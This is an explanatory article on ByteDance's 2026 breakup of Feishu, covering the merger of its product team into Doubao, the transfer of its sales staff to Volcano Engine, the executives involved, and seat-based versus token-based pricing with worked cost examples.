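# ByteDance's July 2026 reorganization of Feishu, Doubao and its cloud unit

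## ByteDance's AI assistant, office software and cloud business before July 2026

On July 30, 2026, ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, broke up Feishu, its workplace-software business. Its product team joined the team behind the AI assistant Doubao, and its marketing, sales and customer-service staff joined Volcano Engine, the cloud-computing unit, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026).

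ByteDance owned Feishu, Doubao and its cloud unit both before and after the July 2026 reorganization, but the three businesses had developed separately, with different customers and different ways of charging them.

### What each business sold, and how it earned money

Feishu is an office app that ByteDance sells abroad as Lark. It combines instant messaging, shared calendars, online documents, audio and video meetings and cloud storage, and it competes with Alibaba's DingTalk and Tencent's WeCom, according to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance’s Office Tool Lark Is Downsizing, Report Says*. Feishu's customers are companies, and 董 (2026), in *飞书发布“豆包工作伙伴”，梁汝波现身发布现场*, names the carmakers NIO, Xpeng and Li Auto, the toy maker Pop Mart, the hotpot chain Haidilao and the AI developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot competes with Doubao.

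Feishu is software as a service (SaaS). Customers use the program over the internet and usually pay a subscription for each employee who has an account, so the seller's income grows when customers hire people or add paid functions. 钟 (2026), in *字节跳动拆分飞书并入豆包火山引擎*, describes Feishu's old business as selling accounts, functions and service. By 2026 the added functions were largely AI. 李 (2026), in *字节跳动调整AI业务组织，对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合*, reported that more than nine in ten of the customers Feishu won in the second quarter bought its AI products at the same time.

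Volcano Engine also sells to companies, providing computing power and the use of AI models. Its main models are called Doubao, like the assistant app, but it offers others too, including the video generator Seedance. Through model as a service (MaaS), customers can use a model in their own programs, for example to answer complaints or sort invoices. The program sends text to Volcano Engine over the internet and gets text back.

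Providers usually bill it by the token, a small piece of text or other data, often a word or part of one. They quote prices per million tokens and charge a higher rate for the model's output than for the customer's input. DW (2026) gives the rates for V4-Flash, a cheap model from DeepSeek, as 14 US cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. At those rates, submitting a 10,000-token report and getting back a 1,000-token summary would cost about a sixth of a cent. Bills become large only with heavy use, and the number of employees hardly matters, so a small firm with a busy program can owe more than a large one whose staff seldom use AI.

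ByteDance's Doubao models were processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day at the start of April 2026, as Cheng (2026) reported in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, and more than 180 trillion by June. That total is a poor guide to sales. Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, specified that it includes ByteDance's own use and the Doubao app's traffic as well as use by outside customers, according to 野生编辑部's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese WeChat account. Market share is a better sign of Volcano Engine's standing with customers. *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟* (丁, 2026) cites a ranking by the research firm IDC that put Volcano Engine first in China for model access over public clouds, with 49.5% of the market.

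The Doubao app, an assistant that the general public uses mainly for free, had by far the most users of the three businesses but very little income. According to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, relayed by 野生编辑部, the app had 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 and took in less than 1 million yuan a day. That works out to less than 0.005 yuan a day per user. Most of the income was commission on purchases through the Douyin shop inside the app (Douyin is TikTok's Chinese counterpart). The computing behind the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day.

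ByteDance had only just begun to charge users. 财新网's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026) links to two of the site's earlier headlines. One from May is about planned paid tiers starting at 68 yuan a month, and one from June is about a paid professional version that could carry out agent tasks and operate the user's computer.

An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Asked to prepare a sales review, a chatbot would write a plausible outline, while an agent would look up the figures in the company's spreadsheet, write the document and put a meeting in the calendar. Tan Dai had described the change a year earlier, saying, "Software is now executing tasks, not just enabling them" (Zhang, 2025, *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades*).

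AI agents made it harder to separate the work of Feishu and Volcano Engine. Before large AI models, according to the commentary *飞书不再独飞，字节要做大豆包* (节点AI, 2026), Feishu handled office collaboration and Volcano Engine handled cloud and technical services. Some customers bought from both, but the two could develop their products separately and occasionally pass each other a sales lead. An office agent needs a model and the computing to run it, which Volcano Engine sold, as well as the documents, chats, meetings and access permissions that a company kept in Feishu. Doubao had also started offering AI applications to companies, so by 钟's count ByteDance had at least three separate teams selling to business customers.

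### The six business units of 2021

The separation dated from a memo of November 2, 2021, in which Liang Rubo, who had succeeded the founder Zhang Yiming as chief executive that year, divided ByteDance into six business units, each with its own head. CGTN's *ByteDance to establish six business units in reorganization* (2021) quotes Liang as saying, "Leaders of these business units will report to me."

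Two of the units ran the video apps TikTok and Douyin, and Douyin's unit also absorbed the news app Toutiao. Dali handled education, and Nuverse handled games. The other two, Lark and a business-services unit, sold to companies. Lark comprised Feishu and its overseas version. CGTN calls the business-services unit BytePlus, while other accounts call it Volcano Engine. In 2021 this cloud business had little to do with chatbots. KrASIA's *TikTok owner ByteDance reshuffles major businesses into six sections* describes it as a provider of computing infrastructure whose unit would offer recommendation algorithms to corporate clients.

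Liang said he wanted to put closely related teams in the same unit. He evidently did not consider office software and cloud services related closely enough, so two businesses that sold to companies shared no manager below the chief executive. The change was still a major promotion for Feishu, which was now at the same level as Douyin, an app with 640 million daily users that September. Feishu's head, Xie Xin, reported directly to Liang.

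The six heads were not Liang's only direct reports for long, if they ever were. By March 2025, twelve executives reported to him, according to *ByteDance*, an organization chart published by The Information (Osawa and Huang, 2025). ByteDance did not yet have an AI assistant in 2021, so that year's structure had no unit for one.

### Feishu's rise and its loss of standing

Feishu began as a tool for ByteDance's own staff. Xie Xin has said that the company tried the products on the market and decided at the end of 2016 to build its own, starting with tools for communication and writing. Sources disagree about when employees switched to it. Liang dates the company-wide switch to 2017, according to 董 (2026) in *字节AI办公大重组*. Xu (2019) reported at the time, in *Bytedance officially launches productivity tool Lark*, that Lark replaced Alibaba's DingTalk inside ByteDance only in November 2018. Both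 dates could be right if staff used both tools for a while, though neither account says so.

ByteDance opened Lark to invited users outside the company on March 21, 2019, and launched it officially in early April. It aimed first at clients outside China while it was still testing Feishu for the home market. It reportedly planned to double the team to 1,000 people by the end of that year. Liang later said he had held Feishu back longer than any other product, with three years between approval and release, whereas ByteDance's consumer apps usually took three months. A year after the launch, TechNode's *Bytedance doubles down on workplace tech with Feishu Lite* (2020) still named Alibaba and Tencent as the market leaders in China, and ByteDance was trying a stripped-down version of the app without the administrative functions for recruitment, procurement and expenses.

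The years after the 2021 promotion were harder. *飞书走出字节核心圈* (奇点湃, 2026), a column written just after the break-up, describes the setbacks. Feishu lost more than 1,000 people in company-wide layoffs in late 2022. In March 2023 Liang told staff that ByteDance was spending at least as much on research and development for Feishu and Volcano Engine as for Douyin and TikTok, and that the return was not very good. The column also includes the rest of his remark, that ByteDance needed to serve businesses well if it was to become a good technology company.

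On March 26, 2024, Xie announced another round of cuts, affecting about 20% of a workforce of roughly 5,000, or around 1,000 jobs. In a letter to employees, Xie blamed the organization's inefficiency and said it was not lean enough. Xie also promised severance pay or transfers, and further work on the AI features. Three months later, Feishu's president stepped down to become an adviser, and nobody took over the post. In May 2025, the developers of Feishu People, its personnel software, moved to ByteDance's internal information-systems department. That September, Zhao Qi took charge of Doubao's product, an appointment that would matter to Feishu in the July 2026 reorganization.

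In February 2026 a rumour spread that Feishu would be merged into Volcano Engine, but ByteDance did not merge them that spring. *飞书年入30亿，还是被豆包“收编”了* (2026), an article in the magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志), says the rumour faded because OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular in China and Feishu's results reached new highs. According to 奇点湃, the two were connected because Feishu was OpenClaw's default messaging app, so developers who wanted to try the agent signed up for Feishu. Feishu's sales staff did later move to Volcano Engine, but the rumour did not mention Doubao, which was also part of the July reorganization.

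Feishu's business grew throughout this period, even as the unit lost rank within ByteDance. The column focuses on that long decline, but it was written after the outcome was known. Caijing magazine put Feishu's annualized revenue for 2025 above 3 billion yuan, with costs still higher than income.

### Doubao's growth and the priorities for 2026

ByteDance launched the Doubao app in August 2023. Two years later it had 157 million monthly users and was the most popular AI app in mainland China, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile reported in Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. ByteDance then spent heavily on promotion. During the Spring Festival Gala of February 2026, China's most-watched television broadcast, Doubao gave out holiday red envelopes and recorded 1.9 billion interactions, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring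 Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). Its daily users passed 200 million after the Lunar New Year holiday.

Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, according to QuestMobile, 172% more than a year earlier. That was more than Alibaba's Qwen, with 167 million, and DeepSeek, with 130 million, combined. Tencent's Yuanbao had just under 50 million, according to a chart in Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026).

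The count covers only standalone AI apps. TechNode's *China’s AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) notes that QuestMobile measured AI plugins and device makers' built-in assistants separately, so the ranking leaves out people who use a rival's AI inside another product. Among standalone apps, Doubao has a wide lead, used by about three quarters of their monthly users in China. Across all these apps, the average user made 93 visits a month and spent 183 minutes in total, or about two minutes a visit. Such short visits suggest quick questions rather than sustained office work.

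Liang had already made the assistant ByteDance's top priority. At an all-staff meeting in January 2026, described in *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026), he set the year's motto as "Scaling New Heights" and named the peak as Doubao and Dola, ByteDance's overseas assistant. He acknowledged that Doubao still trailed the best products in the world. Model access had been the fastest-growing business at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit, over the past year, and Liang argued in the same speech that ByteDance's models would become fully capable only if the company did well both with consumer assistants and with selling model access to companies.

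Sun's account of the speech has no comparable passage about Feishu, though ByteDance's plans for the year did include office work. The first three priorities in KrASIA's *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* (2026) were to invest more in world models (AI systems meant to simulate physical surroundings), keep Seedance near the top of its field, and improve coding ability. The fourth was to make money from Doubao faster, especially in office productivity, the market Feishu had been selling to since 2019.

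## Feishu's product team joins Doubao under Zhao Qi

ByteDance announced the split to staff by email at about 9:30 on the morning of July 30, 2026. Feishu's and Doubao's product teams merged into a new Doubao product team under Zhao Qi, who already ran Doubao. Xie Xin remained head of Feishu but would report to Zhao. *字节跳动To B战略升级* (吕, 2026) reported the terms online by 9:39.

A separate research team, Seed, develops the AI models that are also called Doubao.

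### The new reporting lines

Until then Xie had reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. The merger put at least one manager between them, and probably two.

| Executive | Position | Reported to before July 30 | Reports to since July 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie Xin | Head of Feishu | Liang Rubo | Zhao Qi |
| Tong Yao | Head of product at Feishu | Feishu's management, with a secondary line to Zhao | Works in Zhao's new team; direct manager unclear |
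| Zhao Qi | Head of Doubao | Alex Zhu | Probably still Alex Zhu |

Alex Zhu (Zhu Jun) co-founded Musical.ly, later ran product at TikTok, and has led Flow, ByteDance's AI-product department, since 2023. Zhao took over Doubao in September 2025, reporting to Zhu, according to TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025). Press accounts of the July notice give Zhao's new duties but not Zhao's manager.

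潮涌AI's *终于，张一鸣迎来了「豆包办公」时刻* (2026), a commentary published the next day, is the best evidence that nothing had changed. It puts both Zhu and Liang above Zhao. It also quotes a ByteDance insider who wrote on social media that Xie used to report to Liang but was now "bobo-3", or three levels below him (Bobo is Liang's nickname). Xie would be three levels below Liang only if Zhu stood between Liang and Zhao. In November, 凤凰网科技's *抖音前CEO张楠、飞书创始人谢欣被曝离职，字节跳动回应* (2026) still listed Zhu as vice president of product and strategy.

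On August 6 Zhao attended ByteDance's all-staff meeting alongside Liang, TikTok's chief executive Shou Zi Chew and Volcano Engine's head Tan Dai. The list of executives present in *字节AI战略，变了* (黄, 2026) does not include Zhu. Zhao had clearly become one of the company's public faces, but attending that meeting is weak evidence that Zhao reported directly to Liang.

Xie had run all of Feishu. After the split, Zhao ran the product and Tan took over the sales and service staff, and ByteDance named no single executive to oversee both. If a large customer threatens to leave unless Feishu adds a feature, Tan's account manager needs Zhao's developers to build it. The two executives then have to agree or take the matter to someone above them both, probably Liang.

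Some short reports describe a larger transfer, such as KrASIA's *ByteDance reorganizes AI business*, which has Feishu merging with the product teams of both Doubao and Volcano Engine under Zhao. That appears to be a mistake. 李, 财新网 and TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) all describe a merger of only Feishu's and Doubao's product teams. According to 奇点湃, ByteDance broke up only Feishu, and Volcano Engine received part of it. The error is easy to make because ByteDance presented the change as a way to coordinate all three businesses.

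### The steps before the merger

Zhao's involvement with Feishu began ten months before the merger. On September 24, 2025, ByteDance moved Zhao from human resources to Doubao, where the managers of the mobile app, the desktop app and model strategy began reporting to Zhao. On the same day Tong Yao, who ran product at Feishu, gained a "dotted line" to Zhao, meaning that Tong kept an existing manager but also answered to Zhao for part of the work. According to TAIBO, the purpose was closer cooperation between Doubao and Feishu's office suite.

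Doubao had already lost a manager who knew that kind of software. Qi Junyuan, who ran its desktop version, had founded the work-management tool Teambition and later headed product at Feishu. TAIBO's *Qi Junyuan, the PC head of ByteDance, has resigned* (2025) reported that he resigned in early November 2025, which was six weeks after Zhao's arrival.

The two products started to converge visibly in the summer of 2026. About a month before the announcement, ByteDance linked Doubao and Feishu accounts and let people add their Feishu contacts in Doubao's chat function, according to 字母榜's *吞并飞书，豆包成“豆办”* (2026). In mid-July, ByteDance automatically switched Feishu's question-answering feature to Doubao, which China Entrepreneur treats as one of several signs that the July announcement was not sudden. The magazine also relays an unconfirmed report that ByteDance employees' Feishu accounts had Doubao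 built in well before then.

奇点湃 describes the whole sequence as a slow takeover, in which the dotted reporting line of September 2025 became a solid one. The product changes support this better than Tong's dotted line does. Linking two account systems takes work from developers on both sides, and a company seldom replaces a feature inside one product with another product unless it wants customers to get used to the second. But companies often use dotted lines to make two departments cooperate, so Tong's did not prove that ByteDance had decided on a merger by September 2025. As late as February 2026, Feishu was rumoured to be joining Volcano Engine.

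### The enterprise edition of Doubao

When ByteDance announced the merger, some Feishu customers were already testing a joint product, the Doubao enterprise edition. Feishu's product team had a large part in developing this AI assistant for companies. China Entrepreneur dates its release to late June, about when ByteDance began charging individuals for the professional version of the Doubao app. The professional version cost up to 500 yuan a month, according to 黄, and helped people with their own office tasks. The enterprise edition could also draw on what colleagues had written and said.

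李 reported that it connected to Feishu's documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats, and could answer questions and write new material from a company's knowledge base. Customers did not have to install anything extra to connect it, according to 开柒's *字节重大调整* (2026).

An account manager preparing for a call, for instance, might ask what the company had promised a customer about delivery dates. Assistants of this kind usually search the company's files and messages for relevant passages and pass them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer based on them. The consumer app could answer questions about a file the user uploaded, but with the enterprise edition the account manager would not need to know which file to look for, or whether a colleague had settled the matter in a group chat.

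That convenience is also the main risk, since an assistant that can search everything might show an employee information a manager meant to keep private. 李 lists data isolation, permission controls and security audits as safeguards. Data isolation normally means keeping each customer's information separate. Permission controls limit the assistant to material the person asking is allowed to open, so that a question about average pay does not bring up the salary spreadsheet. Audits keep a record of use, so an administrator can check later who accessed what.

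ByteDance could build much of this on the access rights already recorded in Feishu. Doubao, an app for individuals, had no comparable record of who worked for whom and who could read what. This is probably the most practical reason Feishu's developers were so heavily involved.

It is unclear how well the safeguards worked. 李 and 开柒 describe the product in nearly the same words and cite no specific source, so both accounts probably come from a single briefing. They name the functions without explaining how they work, and neither reports a customer's experience.

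The edition's dependence on Feishu also limited who would buy it. 潮涌AI contrasts the edition with the separate desktop programs that Tencent and Alibaba were offering. Companies already using Feishu could start with little effort, but those with their documents and chats in a competitor's software had much less reason to adopt it.

### The promise to Feishu's customers, and Lark abroad

ByteDance said Feishu's existing products and services would stay the same after the merger (Caixin, 2026). 钛媒体's *谢欣向下汇报，字节十年SaaS梦让位大模型* reports a similar assurance from the company that they would keep running. On August 25, when ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an office agent that works with Feishu, it again told Caixin that it would preserve existing users' rights and services.

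The promise mattered to companies that keep their contracts and meeting records in Feishu. Moving years of documents and access rights to a competitor is slow, and the news that ByteDance had dissolved the unit behind the software could have frightened customers into starting. ByteDance made clear that it was not closing Feishu, but it was vague about how long that would hold. As reported, the promise did not cover prices, future features or the Feishu name.

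In the same announcement, ByteDance said Feishu and Doubao would work together more closely on office products. Taken literally, Feishu cannot both stay the same and merge further with Doubao. The question-answering feature suggests how ByteDance might reconcile the two. Customers who had used it before mid-July could still ask questions in Feishu afterwards, but Doubao now answered them. Customers who had approved the old feature after a security review might reasonably consider that a change.

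ByteDance's reported statements don't specifically address Lark, the overseas version of Feishu. The announcement gave no reason to think Lark would disappear into Doubao, but it also made no separate promise of continuity to Lark's customers. English-language coverage obscures this because it often calls the entire business Lark, as do *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026). A reader abroad might conclude that the overseas product was about to be absorbed into a Chinese chatbot.

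Lark's position is awkward because ByteDance's assistant outside China is Dola, not Doubao. ByteDance could keep Lark separate, connect it to Dola, or offer Lark's customers a version of the enterprise edition. Customers' requirements for where an assistant processes their documents might also vary by country. Lark's origins suggest that Feishu's developers also maintain it. If so, the people who maintain Lark now work for Zhao, whose main product is not aimed at Lark's markets.

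### Xie Xin's demotion

Xie earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Peking University, then worked for Microsoft, the search company Baidu and the travel site Kuxun. Xie joined ByteDance in 2014 as a vice president, initially responsible for internal tools and personnel systems, and also helped run human resources for a time. Feishu came out of this work. This account comes from 鞭牛士's *原飞书、抖音CEO，被曝将从字节跳动离职* (2026).

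Feishu's revenue grew about 60% in 2025 and more than 100% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Caijing magazine figures repeated by 奇点湃, so Xie's demotion should not be read as punishment for poor sales. Feishu declined to comment on the figures, and it was still losing money. A ByteDance employee quoted in 财天COVER's *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (2026) took the new reporting line as a sign of how seriously the group regarded AI, because Xie had been there since Zhang Yiming's days.

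The main claim in 鞭牛士's November 20 report was that Xie would soon leave ByteDance. The company called this inaccurate within about an hour. Xie told friends on WeChat that the story was fake and that replying to messages had wasted a lot of time. Several employees told 凤凰网科技 that Xie was still listed in Feishu's structure.

The same report said that Zhang Nan, a former chief executive of Douyin, was leaving the company and giving up the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut. ByteDance denied that as well. By December 2, however, Zhang had handed over Jianying and become an internal adviser, according to 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026). The denial may have been accurate in that Zhang did not leave ByteDance, but it concealed a change of job. The company's denial alone is therefore not enough to rely on in Xie's case. Xie's own statement is stronger evidence, and as of early December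 there was no report that Xie had left.

### Zhao Qi's record, and whether it suits office software

Zhao also studied computer science at Peking University and stayed for a doctorate. 硅星人's *赵祺入主豆包前* (2026) describes how, in early 2008, Zhao spent two months writing nearly all the code for a football-themed social network. The project failed and left him with a bad neck. He no longer wanted to program, so he tried to become a writer. In 2011 he joined Douban, a Chinese book and film review site where he had interned, to build its e-book service. The service took 362 days to launch. Zhao eventually ran it, and within a year of launch it had 2 million app installations and 100,000 paying readers. He also published a book of stories on the service, priced at 0.99 yuan.

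Zhao then held product jobs at Wandoujia, an app store, and Chelaile, a bus-arrival app. He joined ByteDance in 2017 and soon headed its growth platform, a central team that helped all of ByteDance's apps find users and controlled the company's largest promotional budget. Douyin's daily users rose from about 30 million at the end of 2017 to 600 million in 2020, according to 字母榜's *赵祺握住了豆包的方向盘* (2026). In August 2021 Zhao took charge of Pangle, ByteDance's advertising network. In October 2022 he moved to human resources, where he later handled staffing for the AI teams, and he stayed there until his transfer to Doubao.

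Doubao grew from 157 million monthly users in August 2025, the month before Zhao took over, to 382 million under his management. That is a very large gain, to about 2.4 times its earlier size, but the profile overstates it by giving his starting point as fewer than 100 million about a year earlier. Some of the growth followed the promotion during the Spring Festival Gala, which few product managers could have afforded. Similarly, Douyin's rise owed something to the growth platform and a good deal to the app itself.

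But 字母榜 doubts that this record prepares Zhao for Feishu. A consumer app keeps gaining users as long as people join faster than they leave. A business customer may try the software for three months, spend another six getting the purchase approved, and decide whether to renew only after a year's use. Daily users matter little if the customer then cancels. 字母榜 says all of Zhao's successes were in consumer products.

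That is nearly right, but Pangle is a partial exception. Businesses pay it to place their ads in other companies' apps, and Zhao took it over just as private tutoring firms, among its biggest advertisers, were collapsing. 字母榜 itself reports that he kept the business growing by measuring the return on every advertising slot. Still, advertisers can move their budgets to another network fairly quickly, and they don't store their contracts and internal discussions with Pangle. Running it is therefore only limited preparation for persuading a bank or a carmaker to trust an AI assistant with its files.

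ByteDance's division of the work weakens the objection somewhat. Tan's organization, not Zhao's, now negotiates with Feishu's customers, supports them and seeks renewals, which are the tasks for which Zhao seems least prepared. Zhao also took over the team that built Feishu, and Xie, who has ten years' experience with the product, reports to him. Zhao can rely on their knowledge of office software as long as Xie and other senior people stay, but the gap in his own experience would matter much more if they left.

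Zhao has to decide what the combined team builds first, and his background in consumer apps could lead him to the wrong priorities. The maker of a consumer app can try a new screen on some of its users, see whether they spend more time in the app, and change it again the next week. A company that has trained thousands of employees to use Feishu would rather the buttons stayed where they were. Its administrators may ask for finer access controls, which most employees will never notice and which won't increase user numbers. Such requests now compete for developers with the Doubao app, ByteDance's top priority. At the August all-staff meeting, Zhao said that the market for large AI models was big enough that he did not worry about the financial return, though revenue still mattered. Feishu's customers pay for stability and might have preferred him to put the emphasis on revenue.

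There is little evidence yet of how well Zhao has done. In its December commentary, 字母榜 wrote that Doubao's office business faced considerable challenges and would need a long time to show results, but it did not blame Zhao. By its estimate of how long companies take to buy software, a customer that began a trial on the day of the merger would still have been waiting for approval to buy.

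## Feishu's sales and service staff join the cloud unit under Tan Dai

In its July 30 notice, ByteDance put Feishu's go-to-market (GTM) team, which handles marketing, sales and customer service, under Tan Dai, the president of its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. ByteDance combined the team with Volcano Engine's own GTM staff in a new organization, the Creativity Service Platform (创造力服务平台). Lin Chan, Feishu's head of sales, and Shi Zhijun, its head of strategy and marketing, now reported to Tan. 李 describes a merger with the "corresponding" team at Volcano Engine, so the cloud engineers presumably did not move.

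The platform markets, sells and supports ByteDance's cloud services for companies, including model access (MaaS) and office software (SaaS). In principle, one salesperson can now offer a customer Feishu accounts, the Doubao models and the video generator Seedance.

ByteDance took the word "creativity" from its mission statement, "Inspire Creativity, Enrich Life". According to the technology news site DoNews, the company now interprets that mission as turning computing into intelligence, then using intelligence to improve creativity and experience. Volcano Engine sells computing, the first part of that formula. Customers are unlikely to guess from the name that the platform also sells office software.

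### Tan Dai's business before the merger

A month earlier, at the cloud unit's conference on June 23, Liang Rubo said model access was becoming one of ByteDance's basic businesses. Tan told the business news site Jiemian the same day that Volcano Engine had decided three years earlier to make model access its most important business, when many in the industry still thought selling tokens lost money. He presented that foresight as one of the unit's advantages over competitors.

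IDC's ranking, which gives Volcano Engine a 49.5% share, supports him on sales, though not necessarily on profit. "Public cloud" normally means that customers use models on the supplier's shared servers, so a bank that runs a model on its own machines would not be counted. Neither Jiemian nor 环球网 gave the period the share covers or said whether IDC had measured revenue or tokens. The two measures could produce very different shares. Volcano Engine charges half as much for Doubao 2.1 Turbo as for Doubao 2.1 Pro, so a supplier with many users of cheap models would rank higher by tokens than by revenue.

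Revenue figures for Seedance are even less certain. 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026) reports market rumors that the model was taking in more than 1 billion yuan a month. Tan replied that every figure in circulation was too high, but he did not give the correct one. He joked that the finance department asked him every day whether he was hiding revenue.

In October, despite his denial, the Chinese business account SeeMotion (看身手) repeated the rumour, comparing roughly 1 billion yuan a month at Volcano Engine with about 3 billion yuan for Feishu in all of 2025. Even if Seedance earned only half the rumoured amount, it would bring in about 6 billion yuan a year, twice as much as Feishu. This helps explain why Feishu's sales staff joined Tan's unit, rather than his staff joining Feishu.

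Reporters also asked Tan in June whether Volcano Engine might list its shares separately. Investors were paying high prices for AI developers, and the Hong Kong-listed company Zhipu had passed a market value of 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars the day before, according to 第一财经. Tan answered that, as far as he knew, there was no current plan to list. His answer, five weeks before the reorganization, did not rule out a later listing. The merger would now complicate one, because investors would be buying a sales organization that depends partly on software developed by Zhao Qi's team at Doubao.

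### Selling accounts and selling tokens

Feishu's and Volcano Engine's sales staff had been doing rather different jobs. The table shows the usual pattern for each, though large customers often negotiate their own terms.

| | Feishu, sold by the seat | Doubao models, sold by the token |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Senior management or the IT department, on behalf of the whole staff | Developers, or the department that needs a particular program |
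| Contract | A number of accounts for a set period | A price list and a bill for actual use |
| Revenue | Mostly known at signing; changes with headcount and renewals | Known only after use; can change from day to day |
| Main cost of serving the customer | Staff for development, setup, training and support | Computing for every request, plus help with connecting the model |

A "seat" is one employee's account. According to Lark's help pages, an administrator can make a small purchase simply by choosing the number of accounts, a start date, and either monthly renewal or a fixed term in years. The largest plan has no list price and requires a salesperson.

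Adding another account costs a software company little, but the people who develop, sell and support the software are expensive. China Entrepreneur relays an estimate that Feishu spent between 3.2 and 4 billion yuan a year on staff, enough to use up all of its annualized revenue of a little over 3 billion. Sharing a sales force with a larger business is one way to reduce that cost, though ByteDance may have had other aims as well.

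A company that sells tokens has higher computing costs each time a customer uses its model. In June, a reporter asked Tan about a "margin trap", in which the most active users of an AI product become the least profitable. This mainly affects companies that charge a flat fee, since a token seller's income rises along with its costs. Tan called selling tokens a very healthy business and said he did not know who thought otherwise, but he gave no profit margin.

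Income from tokens is also harder to predict than income from a seat contract, which stays the same however much customers use the service. Tan said that before Seedance 2.0, customers used ByteDance's video models far more at weekends than on working days, a sign that people were playing with them. Afterwards, weekday use was far higher.

The two jobs overlap in part, however. Tan told Jiemian that companies want more than a model. They also need to connect it to their internal systems and data, verify the identity of their agents and comply with regulations. Volcano Engine sells tools for this to customers whether or not they write code. Such projects need patient advisers who understand how a customer works, and Feishu's service staff have experience of that.

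### The annual bill for a company of 1,000 people

This example shows how much the two ways of charging can differ. It uses Lark's price in place of Feishu's, and a customer in mainland China may pay a different amount. Lark Pro cost $12 per user per month on November 15, 2026, according to Toolradar's *Lark Pricing 2026* (2026). Lark's 2024 plan table limited Pro to 500 users, so a company of 1,000 would probably need the Enterprise plan, whose price Lark gives only on request. The example assumes that Enterprise also costs $12 per user per month.

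The example uses Volcano Engine's June 2026 list prices for Doubao 2.1 Pro, which were 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens. Cached input, which the system had recently processed and could reuse, cost 1.2 yuan per million tokens. The example assumes 250 working days a year and 7 yuan to the dollar, and it leaves out taxes, discounts and the cost of building the programs.

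Suppose first that the company runs a chatbot for its staff, and each employee asks it 20 questions a day. The program sends the model 5,000 tokens with each question, including passages from company documents, and gets 500 tokens back. None of the input is cached. Each answer costs 0.045 yuan.

Now suppose each employee instead gives an agent two tasks a day, such as preparing a sales review. An agent usually resends its instructions and earlier results to the model at each step, so the example assumes that each task uses 1 million input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 20,000 output tokens. One task costs 2.76 yuan: 1.20 for new input, 0.96 for cached input and 0.60 for output.

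| Purchase | Calculation for one year | Cost in yuan | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 office accounts | 1,000 × $12 × 12 months | About 1.01 million | 144,000 |
| Chatbot answers | 5 million × 0.045 yuan | 225,000 | About 32,000 |
| Agent tasks | 500,000 × 2.76 yuan | 1.38 million | About 197,000 |

Compared with the office accounts, the chatbot would cost less than a quarter as much and the agent over a third more.

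The agent's bill also depends on caching and the choice of model. Without cached input, it would rise to 3.3 million yuan. With caching and Turbo at half the price of Pro, it would fall to 690,000 yuan. The accounts are easier to budget for. Lark advertises a 16.6% saving for yearly payment, which would reduce their bill to about $120,000 if the $12 price does not already include it.

Token prices can also rise. The Securities Times reported that the shortest requests to Doubao 1.6, the main model in June 2025, cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. At those prices, the chatbot would have cost 40,000 yuan a year instead of 225,000. Tan defended the increase by saying that the value of each token had risen faster than its price. That may be true of an agent that finishes a long task, but a company whose chatbot only looks up the holiday policy would do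 better with a cheaper model.

ByteDance seems to be bringing token pricing into office software too. 华尔街见闻's *飞书aily与豆包工作融合后将大幅降价* cites unnamed insiders who told Jiemian in September that ByteDance would combine Feishu's AI product aily with Doubao Work, charge for the combined product entirely by tokens used, and cut the price sharply. Feishu had not confirmed this when the report appeared.

The change would make sense for ByteDance because, at list prices, two agent tasks a day would cost more than an employee's whole Lark subscription. Including unlimited use in the subscription could therefore lead into the margin trap. But the change would also expose customers to unpredictable bills. Feishu 8.0, launched on September 15, lets administrators cap AI use and restrict expensive models, according to 吴 (2026), in *飞书 CEO 谢欣：飞书与豆包工作是 AI 时代的最优解*. Sales staff who used to talk mainly about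 the number of accounts will now have to help customers estimate how much AI their employees will use.

### One sales force for products that other teams build

ByteDance had already split development from sales for two other products, the coding tool TRAE and the agent-building tool Coze. Teams on the Doubao side developed the enterprise editions, and Volcano Engine sold them. Development stayed on the Doubao side when the August transfer brought TRAE and Coze into Doubao's organization.

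Tan said in June that Volcano Engine was working with chip designers, internet companies and software firms to use TRAE and the Doubao coding models in their development work. Those customers employ many programmers and were likely buyers of model access, so the cloud unit's salespeople could offer TRAE to people they already dealt with. Feishu is a harder case because its customers include hotpot restaurants and toy makers, where the person who chooses a chat program for every employee may never have bought access to an AI model. TRAE and Coze therefore suggest that the arrangement can work for technical products, but they are weaker evidence for office software.

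The main gain is that a customer can get a complete AI system from one seller. At Feishu's September conference, Liang said companies could use Doubao Work with Feishu, and could also build their own agents on Volcano Engine and connect them to Feishu, DoNews reported. A carmaker that wanted an agent to handle warranty claims might previously have dealt with one ByteDance team about its documents and another about the model. Now one account manager could arrange both and negotiate a single discount.

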